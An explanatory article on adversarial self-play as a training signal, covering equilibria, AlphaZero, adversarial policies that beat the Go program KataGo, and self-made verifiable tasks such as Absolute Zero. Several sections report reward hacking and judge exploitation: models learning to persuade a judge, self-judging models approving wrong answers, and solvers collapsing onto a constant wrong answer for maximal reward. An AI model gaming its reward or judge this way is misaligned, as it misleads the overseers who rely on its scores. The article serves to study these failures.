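# Adversarial self-play as a training signal, with and without ground truth

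## Self-play and where its score comes from

Adversarial self-play trains an AI system by making it compete against copies of itself. It is best known from board games, where programs that learned Go, chess and shogi this way play at a superhuman level. Researchers have since applied it to language models, which now play against themselves at mathematics, programming and argument. Self-play is appealing partly because it needs little human data, since the system generates its own practice games and provides an opponent of its own strength.

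Someone or something outside the system has to decide who won, and training will push both players towards whatever gets them declared the winner. In Go, the rules determine the result. On a disputed fact or a legal claim, a person or another model has to judge, and the players may get better at persuading the judge without getting better at answering the question correctly.

### Learning from a score

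In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which changes the surroundings and brings a reward. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward it can expect. Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, that the designer specifies the agent's goal but not how the agent should behave. For a language model, according to Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the model itself. A whole answer may earn a single reward, so training works as intended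 only if that number reflects what the designer wanted. When a policy raises the reward without doing what the designer wanted, researchers call it reward hacking.

Once a second agent enters, each agent's reward depends on what the other does. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Write μ and ν for the two players' policies and R(μ, ν) for the payoff that the player using μ can expect; the opponent then expects −R(μ, ν). An equilibrium is a pair of policies μ₀ and ν₀ from which neither player gains by changing only their own, so that for every alternative μ and ν

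R(μ, ν₀) ≤ R(μ₀, ν₀) ≤ R(μ₀, ν).

In such a game, the highest score one player can guarantee equals the lowest score the other can hold them to. This is the minimax theorem, which Ding traces to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The game therefore has a definite value, and "playing well" can be defined without reference to a particular opponent.

Self-play is a way to search for such an equilibrium. In a symmetric game, one policy can play both sides, with the board turned round for the second player, so ordinary single-agent training methods apply. According to the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything. With hidden information, or when the players' interests are not strictly opposed, the policy can cycle instead. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that favours rock learns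 to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again, and a new opponent could exploit it at every stage.

Even when training converges to an equilibrium, the players' answers may not be correct. Equilibrium means only that neither player can raise its score on its own, and whether a high score indicates a correct answer depends on how the game awards points.

### Three cases of ground truth

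Ground truth is the correct answer or outcome, regardless of what the players or the judge believe. Whether anyone can access it matters a great deal for training.

Sometimes the truth can be checked immediately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main areas where this is possible: symbolic software can verify mathematics, test suites can run code, proof assistants can check formal proofs line by line, databases can confirm recorded facts, and games have results. From here on, "checker" means any program, proof assistant or answer key that marks an answer by a fixed procedure outside the model.

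In other cases the truth exists, but checking it is impossible or impractical to do thousands of times a day. Whether a ship stopped at a port on a past voyage is a fact, but nobody can check it if no log survives. Whether a summary of a very long document misstates something important is also a fact, but checking may take as long as reading the document. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring by written criteria, states that programs cannot verify the vast majority of real-world tasks. However, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed self-play studies of language models in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found that the studies were concentrated in areas where a checker exists.

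People dispute whether some questions have a factual answer at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* recounts the English case of *Garner v Burr* (1951). Parliament had made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. Burr fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it on a road with a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision because the Act was aimed at anything on wheels that a tractor might tow. More evidence about the coop would not have settled the disagreement.

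Legal philosophers disagree about whether such cases have right answers. Dworkin, in *No Right Answer?*, held that hard cases do, and rejected contrary arguments from vagueness, legal positivism and the mere existence of controversy. Endicott (2000), in *Vagueness in Law*, maintains that vague law leaves its application indeterminate in many cases. This disagreement matters for designing a training signal. The chicken coop case, on Dworkin's view, is like the unlogged voyage in having an answer that is hard to reach. If Endicott is right, some legal questions have no right answer for a score to track, and a score can at most rank how well each side argued. Matters of taste and preference raise a similar difficulty, and Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the ground truth there as a spread of human preferences with no single correct output.

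### The same loop with two scorers

Contract law gives a convenient example because small changes in the facts flip the answer. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law partly reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, describes a shipowner who carries a merchant's cargo to Portsmouth but puts into another port on the way. If the merchant agreed to pay on condition that the ship sail directly, the merchant owes nothing, but the shipowner is not in breach because he never promised to sail directly. If the shipowner had also made that promise, the same stop would be a breach.

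The table shows the same training loop applied to a game of Go and to the question of whether the shipowner breached the contract. The Go column follows AlphaZero, as described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The contract column follows the set-up in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), but uses a contract instead of mathematics problems.

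| Step | A game of Go | "Was this contract breached?" |
|---|---|---|
| Cast the players | One network plays both Black and White | One language model plays both the answerer, who proposes an answer, and the critic, who attacks it |
| Play | The two sides place stones in turn until the game ends | The answerer gives a verdict with reasons, and the critic replies |
| Score | The rules give +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss | A judge reads the exchange and votes; the answerer receives the share *r* of the votes, the critic 1 − *r* |
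| Update | Training shifts the network towards better predictions of the result and stronger moves | Training shifts the model towards the arguments that earned more |
| Repeat | The updated network plays the next games | The updated model argues the next cases |

The columns differ in engineering. AlphaZero searches through many continuations before each move, while a language model writes without this search. The rewards in the contract column add up to one instead of zero, which, as Kenton and colleagues point out, does not change the equilibria. What the reward means depends only on the scoring row, so these differences don't affect it.

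The rules of Go define who won, so they can't be wrong about the winner, and a novice can apply them to a game between players far stronger than any human. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based their proposal for training language models in *AI safety via debate* on this observation, and described AlphaZero as "our debate model with human judge replaced with rules of Go".

Putting the judge back changes where the reward comes from, but the rest of the loop cannot detect the change. Kenton and colleagues drew eight independent votes from the judge, itself a language model, and rewarded each player with its share of the votes, so six votes for the answerer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The votes record the judge's opinion, so if the answerer persuades the judge to read a condition as a promise, it still gets the reward, and the update makes that style of argument more likely. Judge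 exploitation means winning more often through the judge's systematic errors instead of through better answers.

The shipping dispute also shows how easily one question can involve all three cases of ground truth. Anyone can look up the wording of the clause. The only record of whether the ship stopped may be a lost log. Whether the clause made direct sailing a condition, a promise or both is a matter of interpretation, since the Restatement requires no particular form of words. If the merchant wants to end a longer contract over the stop, the breach must be "material", and Bruner and O'Connor, in their construction-law treatise, find no adequate common-law standard for that term.

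Courts talk as if a verdict can be mistaken, even if what a court decides is the law between the parties. In *Garner v Burr*, the Lord Chief Justice wrote that the magistrates "ought to have found" that the coop was a vehicle. A training signal for legal argument needs the same distinction between winning and being right, even where people disagree about what makes an answer right.

### Three tests of a reliable signal

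A score does not have to be perfect to be useful. It counts here as a reliable signal if it passes three tests:

1. Better answers score higher at the start, before the players have trained against the score.
2. Better answers still score higher after the players have trained to win.
3. The designers can notice when this stops being so.

Many scores are unreliable from the start. Yu and colleagues asked nine models to pick the better answer in 150 comparisons where length, formatting or a confident tone favoured the worse one. Averaged over these three traps, the models' accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 per cent, about as good as guessing. With written criteria to judge by, it ranged from 64 to 84 per cent. The comparisons were deliberately difficult, so the results give little evidence of how these judges perform on everyday material, but they do show weaknesses that a trained player would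 look for.

A score that is informative at the start of training can stop being informative later. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train towards the answers it had accepted. There was no opponent. Before training, the model accepted about 96 per cent of its correct answers and 65 per cent of its wrong ones, a difference of 31 percentage points, so the score did carry information. After training, it accepted 91 per cent of the wrong ones, and the difference had shrunk to 6 points. The share of all answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while true accuracy stayed near 20 per cent.

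Zhou also gives the arithmetic behind the gap. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, and *m* the rate at which it rejects correct ones. Then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*,

which can never exceed 1 − *a*. A model that is nearly always right leaves little room for inflation. Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and when it could reason normally the gap came to only about 0.09 to 0.13. So the danger is greatest on questions that the model mostly gets wrong, which are also the ones where training has most to offer.

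The second test applies to checkers too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes only one way they can fail, which is to pass an incorrect solution, for example a program that satisfies a weak set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a broader problem: measures of search quality or cost are perfectly checkable but can still be gamed, because "the check isn't the goal". The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish what a checker verifies from what its designer wanted, since a checker can apply its own criterion without error and still reward the wrong thing.

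Noticing the failure is often the hardest part. In Zhou's training loop, the judge approved nearly every answer, and the decline showed up only when the answers were checked against a key that neither the judge nor the training ever used. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about when to stop training. In their comparison run without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and a designer who lacks the true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaked. A score can also come to measure something else without any number looking odd. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) found that a score for how well legal arguments withstood attack had become a count of the expected authorities they cited.

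Researchers get round this by training on problems whose answers they know, hiding those answers from the judge and the players, and using them only to audit the result. Kenton and colleagues did this with mathematics. The audit is sound for the problems it covers, but applying its result to questions without an answer key requires a further inference. If a question has no agreed fact, researchers must first decide what "better" means.

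### The possible sources of a score

The rules of a game are the cleanest source of a score, though how well a win measures the quality of the play is still an open question. In mathematics and code, a checker can supply the score, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets one model write exercises as task-setter and attempt them as solver. Designers who have no checker for the skill they want can train the model on a substitute game with rules and see whether the skill transfers. They can also do without an outside source by rewarding the answer that most of the model's own samples give, but *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) notes that this majority-vote reward reinforces any error the samples share. The remaining option is a judge who hears both sides. Irving and colleagues call this debate and base it on the claim that "it is harder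 to lie than to refute a lie".

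## What a win in a game does and does not prove

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero, starting from random play and knowing only the rules, beat a leading program in each of chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. But the result of a game applies only to the two players in it. A program that beats every opponent it meets in training can still lose to a strategy that a beginner would defeat.

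### How AlphaZero learns from results

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position *s* and outputs a vector **p**, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a number *v*, which estimates the result of the game. A win is +1 and a loss is −1. In symbols, (**p**, *v*) = *f*θ(*s*), where θ denotes the network's adjustable parameters. These are random at first, so neither output is useful yet.

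Before each move, the program searches possible continuations by simulating many lines of play from the current position and building them into a tree. At each branch, the simulation favours moves that have a high probability in **p**, that have led to positions with good values of *v*, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**. These usually favour better moves than **p** does, because the search has considered the opponent's replies. The program picks moves from **π** for both sides until the game ends.

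The rules then fix the actual result, *z*. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises wrong predictions of the result, and −**π**ᵀ log **p** pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The remaining term, scaled by the constant *c*, discourages large parameters.

Suppose the network gives *v* = 0.8 to a type of position from which the player wins three games in ten and loses seven. The average result is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The average squared error is 2.28 at *v* = 0.8 and falls to its minimum, 0.84, at *v* = −0.4, so training moves the estimate down. Training can correct the network's error without anyone noticing it because *z* comes from the rules and not from the network.

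Self-play tends to expose overestimates. If *v* is too high after a certain move, the search favours that move and the program plays it often, which gives the other side many chances to find the refutation. Underestimates are harder to correct because the program avoids the move and collects few results from it. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to **p** so that the search sometimes tries neglected moves.

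The game result, *z*, can correct the model's estimates only for the kinds of position that come up in self-play. It also depends on how the two copies played, and perfect play might have produced a different result. If both copies misjudge a position in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake, and the results reinforce the wrong estimate.

AlphaZero still became very strong. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

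Even so, people disputed what the chess match proved. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the fixed minute per move and the small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. The objection was fair, but when DeepMind, the company behind AlphaZero, later ran 1,000 games under conditions closer to a tournament's, AlphaZero was still stronger, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839.

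### What equilibrium guarantees

A longer list of defeated opponents gives more evidence of strength, but it is not a guarantee. The minimax theorem describes what a guarantee would look like. In symbols, for a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, among which players may choose at random,

max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of R(μ, ν) = V.

Suppose the first player commits to a policy μ and the opponent then chooses the most damaging reply ν. If both play optimally, the first player's expected payoff is V, the value of the game, and it is the same if the opponent commits first. A player who uses an equilibrium policy can therefore expect at least V against any opponent, even one that knows the full policy and has trained only to beat it. In a symmetric game V is zero, so an equilibrium player never loses on average.

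An equilibrium policy can guarantee that a player won't lose on average, but it doesn't guarantee the largest possible win. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. That policy only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every game.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) uses exploitability to describe how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. Exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent would earn above V, so an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. Researchers can compute it exactly for some small games but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. They can instead train an attacker against a fixed policy and count its wins, which gives a lower bound. A successful attack proves that the policy is exploitable, but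 a failed attack does not prove that it is unexploitable, because a better attacker may exist.

### Cycles and spinning tops

The table puts numbers on the rock-paper-scissors cycle, with each generation favouring the option that defeats its predecessor's favourite.

| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Wins against the previous generation | Losses against the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
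| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | – | – |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 44% | 28% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 44% | 28% |

Generation 4 is the same as generation 1, although the last two columns on their own appear to show three improvements in a row. Against every generation, an opponent who always plays the right counter wins 60 per cent of games and loses 20 per cent.

AlphaGo Zero used a test of this kind, replacing its best network only when a new one won more than 55 per cent of their games. In the table, each generation wins 61 per cent of the games that are not draws, so a cycling player could keep passing such a test for ever. AlphaZero dropped the test and trained against its latest version.

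Go has no simultaneous moves, but it contains cycles too. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves this by constructing a set of strategies, each with its own identification number. Each strategy encodes its number in its opening moves and decodes the opponent's number from theirs. A fixed table then determines which of the two should win, and both play to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one large cycle, as long as the players can exchange enough information before either result becomes impossible. In tic-tac-toe they can exchange 5.58 bits, which is enough for 47 strategies. In Go, each player can use the 180 points on their own half of the board to send about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

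These strategies are weak, and nobody would play them in earnest. For training, it matters whether strong strategies also form cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling at that level. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to nearly everything. The middle is wide because mediocre players can have many styles that counter one another. The shape narrows near the top because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and skill decides most games.

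"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proposes that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are common among strategies of middling skill and rare among the strongest. The paper tested this by sampling about 1,000 search programs per game, some of them designed to lose, and recording which beat which. All the real games it examined fit the pattern, while some games that theorists had invented for study did not. But the samples covered a tiny part of the possible strategies. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷, and the Go experiment used a three-by-three board. For full-sized Go, the rarity of cycles among the strongest strategies is a reasonable hypothesis with only indirect support.

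This cycle is why designers often train a player against a population of opponents. Suppose the player in the table faces an opponent drawn at random from generations 1, 2 and 3. On average, that opponent plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. No policy can win more often than it loses against that opponent, so the reward no longer pushes the player round the cycle.

Czarnecki and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations with their sampled strategies. They began with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that could beat the population on average. Training cycled when the population was small, but above a critical size it reached the strongest strategies in almost all the real games.

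Beating every member of the training population is provably progress if the population contains a whole level of strategies. The top level consists of all the strategies that an equilibrium of the game uses. Removing those and finding an equilibrium among the rest gives the next level, and so on. A new strategy that beats every member of a population containing a whole level must come from a higher level. Designers cannot find out how large a level is without working through the whole game tree, which would let them solve the game directly, so in practice they aim for variety. For example, AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, trained alongside "exploiter" agents that looked for weaknesses in the main players.

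### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

If the top is as narrow as the hypothesis suggests, cycles should pose little risk to a program that plays Go far better than any human. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

Their attacker also resembled AlphaZero, but it trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own moves. During search, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not see the network's parameters, and in the game it could only place stones and pass. A new network would lose nearly every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues started the attacker against early versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as it improved.

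The first attacker exploited the way Go games are scored. A game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules KataGo trained under give no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them. The attacker secured a corner and left a few stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the attacker won on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search.

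One could call the attacker's wins a technicality, although KataGo had trained on exactly the scoring rule that decided them. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass when passing could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games, so the researchers trained another.

The new attacker won by capturing stones. In Go, a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker induced KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

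These experiments measure search in visits, the number of simulations a program runs before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the attacker. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker's training used about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

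The attacker is not a good Go player. Amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent.

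Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the idea that high-level play is mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The theorems about spinning tops still hold, because they rank whole levels of strategies and allow a single strong player to lose to a weak one. But the cycle casts doubt on the assumption that KataGo is near the top of the shape. Its record against humans and other programs could not establish that, because none of those opponents had played this way.

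Self-play probably missed the weakness because large rings are rare in ordinary games. Both copies of KataGo misjudged them, so neither was likely to build the attack, and the result *z* almost never contradicted the estimate. The effect of a small change in the training data supports this explanation. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it eventually won none of 50 games against a newer network that used only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

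### Three defences and new attackers

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then studied whether a more serious effort could make a Go program safe from such attacks. Go should be a favourable case, since the rules are fixed, an attacker has few possible actions, and better defence need not weaken ordinary play.

They tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, starts some training games from ring positions. By December 2023 the developers had been using it for a year and had added more positions as players found new versions of the attack.

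For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go.

The remaining defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods of points. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that, with enough search, it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

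All the defences worked against the attacks that the defenders had trained on, or made attacks more expensive. None held up against attackers trained afterwards:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or the defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
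| More attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are hard to compare because the amount of search differs, and more search sometimes helped the defenders considerably. The separate attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies this research, reports that the 65 per cent in the first row fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits.

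Unlike the attacks that use rings, the "gift" attack exploits a rule that forbids a player to recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones. Its play relied on taking one back, but the rule blocked the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marked the moves that the rule made illegal. But positions where the rule reverses the outcome are probably so rare in self-play that the network had not learned to allow for them.

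The nine-round experiment shows most clearly why the defences fell short. Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it had just faced and kept beating the earlier ones. To a human, the new attacks look like small variations on the same ring and are equally hard to defend against, but the defender's training did not carry over from one to another. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, so nine rounds covered only a small part of the possible attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work.

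The transformer experiment rules out the convolutional architecture as the sole cause of the ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate, since a player that only faces opponents of equal strength that evaluate positions the same way has little reason to explore strategies that would expose a shared mistake. They suggest methods that train a population of players or aim more directly at an equilibrium. One such method has mastered Stratego, which has a far larger game tree than Go, but nobody has shown that it would remove the weakness in a Go program as strong as KataGo.

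*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a diverse set of situations that expose such weaknesses in an existing agent. It is much faster than the methods used against KataGo because it does not have to train an attacker.

According to the KataGo project's training site, KataGo's self-play began moving to transformer networks in August 2026, and the strongest network on the site is now a transformer. Given what happened to the earlier transformer, the new architecture alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness, but only new attacks on these networks could show whether it remains. According to the site, its strength ratings may also be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another, and the project uses a variety of networks in the rating games "to avoid rock-paper-scissors".

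KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in Seoul. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Shin received a two-stone handicap and had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin avoided fighting and won that game by 11.5 points. No single number for KataGo's strength can explain both why the best human needed two stones to win narrowly and why the researcher with the ring attack could give KataGo nine stones and still win.

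### Games that need a partner

All these problems arise in games where the players' interests are strictly opposed, the case with the strongest theoretical guarantees. If two self-play runs of such a game reach different equilibria, each policy still secures its side of the value V against any opponent, so players from different runs can face each other without any prior understanding. This is not true in games that involve cooperation.

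Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrated the difficulty in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) with a game about levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they receive its reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because two copies of the same policy can always match and get the full reward. Separate runs may settle on different levers, so players from two runs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. Two strangers would each get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out.

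Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has a more complex version of the same problem. Each player sees the other players' cards but not their own, and the team has a limited number of hints to help one another play cards in the right order. The score is exact, with a maximum of 25. A pair trained together can adopt a private code in which a hint about red cards means "play your newest card", while another pair can use the same hint to mean "discard your newest card". Each pair does well, and neither member gains by abandoning the code alone, so both codes are equilibria. But when a player from one pair plays with a player from the other, they misread each other's hints.

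Hu, Lerer and colleagues addressed this by randomly relabelling features such as colour for one partner during training, so that a code that depended on an arbitrary label stopped working. Their agents scored higher with separately trained partners than ordinary self-play agents did, and in a preliminary test they also did better with people.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. None is strong enough to win alone at the start, so they have to support one another's moves and decide whom to trust. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program on a version without messages, using no human games. It played at a superhuman level in a two-player variant, where the minimax theorem applies. But with all seven players, it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of programs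 trained on human games. More self-play would not necessarily fix this, because the copies already cooperate well with one another and their score does not depend on how people play.

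## Self-made tasks marked by a program or proof checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a problem, a checker compares the final answer with a known correct one, and training reinforces the attempts that matched. Only the final answer affects the reward, so the model works out its own reasoning steps. People usually have to write the problems and supply the answers, but self-play can replace that work if the model writes problems whose answers a computer can calculate.

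### One cycle of Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built such a system around short Python programs. One language model plays both task-setter and solver. Suppose the task-setter writes a program that sorts a list of words and joins their first letters, and gives it the input "pear, fig, apple". The cycle continues as follows:

1. Python runs the program and records the output, "afp". The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
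2. The solver sees the program and the input but not the output, and makes several attempts to predict it.
3. Python compares each prediction with the recorded output.
4. Training updates the model on the rewards for both roles.

The task-setter never has to know the answer to its own exercise, so its mistakes cannot corrupt the answer key.

The solver earns 1 for a correct prediction and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. Let *r* be the share of its attempts that are correct. The task-setter then earns

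1 − *r* if 0 < *r* < 1, and 0 if *r* = 0 or *r* = 1.

If the solver succeeds three times in eight, the task-setter's reward is 0.625; if it succeeds once in eight, the reward is 0.875. The two roles are only partly opposed, because the task-setter gains when the solver fails but gets nothing for an impossible task. Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty, although the reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves.

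The system also uses two variants of the exercise. In one, the solver receives the program and its output and looks for an input, and any input that produces the output counts. In the other, the solver receives a few inputs and outputs with a short description and writes the program, which Python then tests on further examples the solver has not seen.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returns its input unchanged. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in code, and its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, which had learned from 57,000 curated problems. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training exercises were about programs. Larger models gained more, with the average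 rising 5.7 points at three billion parameters and 13.2 at fourteen billion.

Most of this improvement comes from a steady supply of exercises with reliable answers, and only a small part comes from the contest between the roles. In one comparison with a general-purpose model of the same size, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, not the task-setter. The average still rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles.

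### Filtering the tasks and marking the answers

Absolute Zero uses Python both to screen tasks and to mark answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses to find out which one keeps training stable. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs, as in the example above, and varied three things.

Pu and colleagues based the solver's reward on either Python's output or agreement among the solver's own answers. Under the agreement rule, the solver answered each exercise 16 times, and an answer that appeared 12 times received a reward of 0.75 whether or not it was right. The task-setter received a higher reward when the solver failed, as measured against either Python's output or the output the task-setter had claimed. They also turned a filter on or off. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully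 and gave the same output twice. Without it, anything in a readable format was admitted.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language that the model had never seen. The language has 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The table gives final accuracy for the seven configurations. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

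| Filter | Task-setter's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Computed output | Computed output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Computed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Computed output | Computed output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claimed output | Computed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
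| Off | Computed output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the filter learned, while accuracy fell to almost zero in every run without it. How the unfiltered runs failed depended on the solver's reward. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer 16 times, even if it is wrong. Once it does, all its attempts score the same, so training can no longer correct it. Within about 200 training steps, these solvers had near-perfect rewards and near-zero accuracy.

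The solvers marked against Python's output failed because, without the filter, the task-setter produced programs whose output varied from run to run. For example, the output might depend on the order in which Python stored a collection of items. The marks relied on the output of a single run, so they no longer distinguished good predictions from bad ones.

The artificial language has no such programs, and there the solvers marked against computed outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy without the filter, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tested is enough without it. Their results support that conclusion only for settings like Python, where a task can lack a definite answer. They explain the exception by noting that the artificial language rules out such tasks automatically.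 The differences at the top of that column are also small. With 150 test problems, the sampling error is about four percentage points, so 0.58 without the filter is hardly distinguishable from 0.60 with it.

Pu and colleagues also report that, surprisingly, among the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, training collapsed sooner when the task-setter's reward used real outputs. They suggest that such a task-setter writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. On the artificial language, however, final scores were higher with real outputs (0.38) than without (0.18), so the effect may not be general.

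In the third row of the table, neither reward used a computed output, yet accuracy on Python rose from 0.14 to 0.67. The training still used some ground truth, because a computer had run every program twice before the solver saw it, which made it very likely that each exercise had one definite answer. No comparable filter exists for the shipowner's contract, because nobody can run a disputed clause twice to see whether it has a single correct reading.

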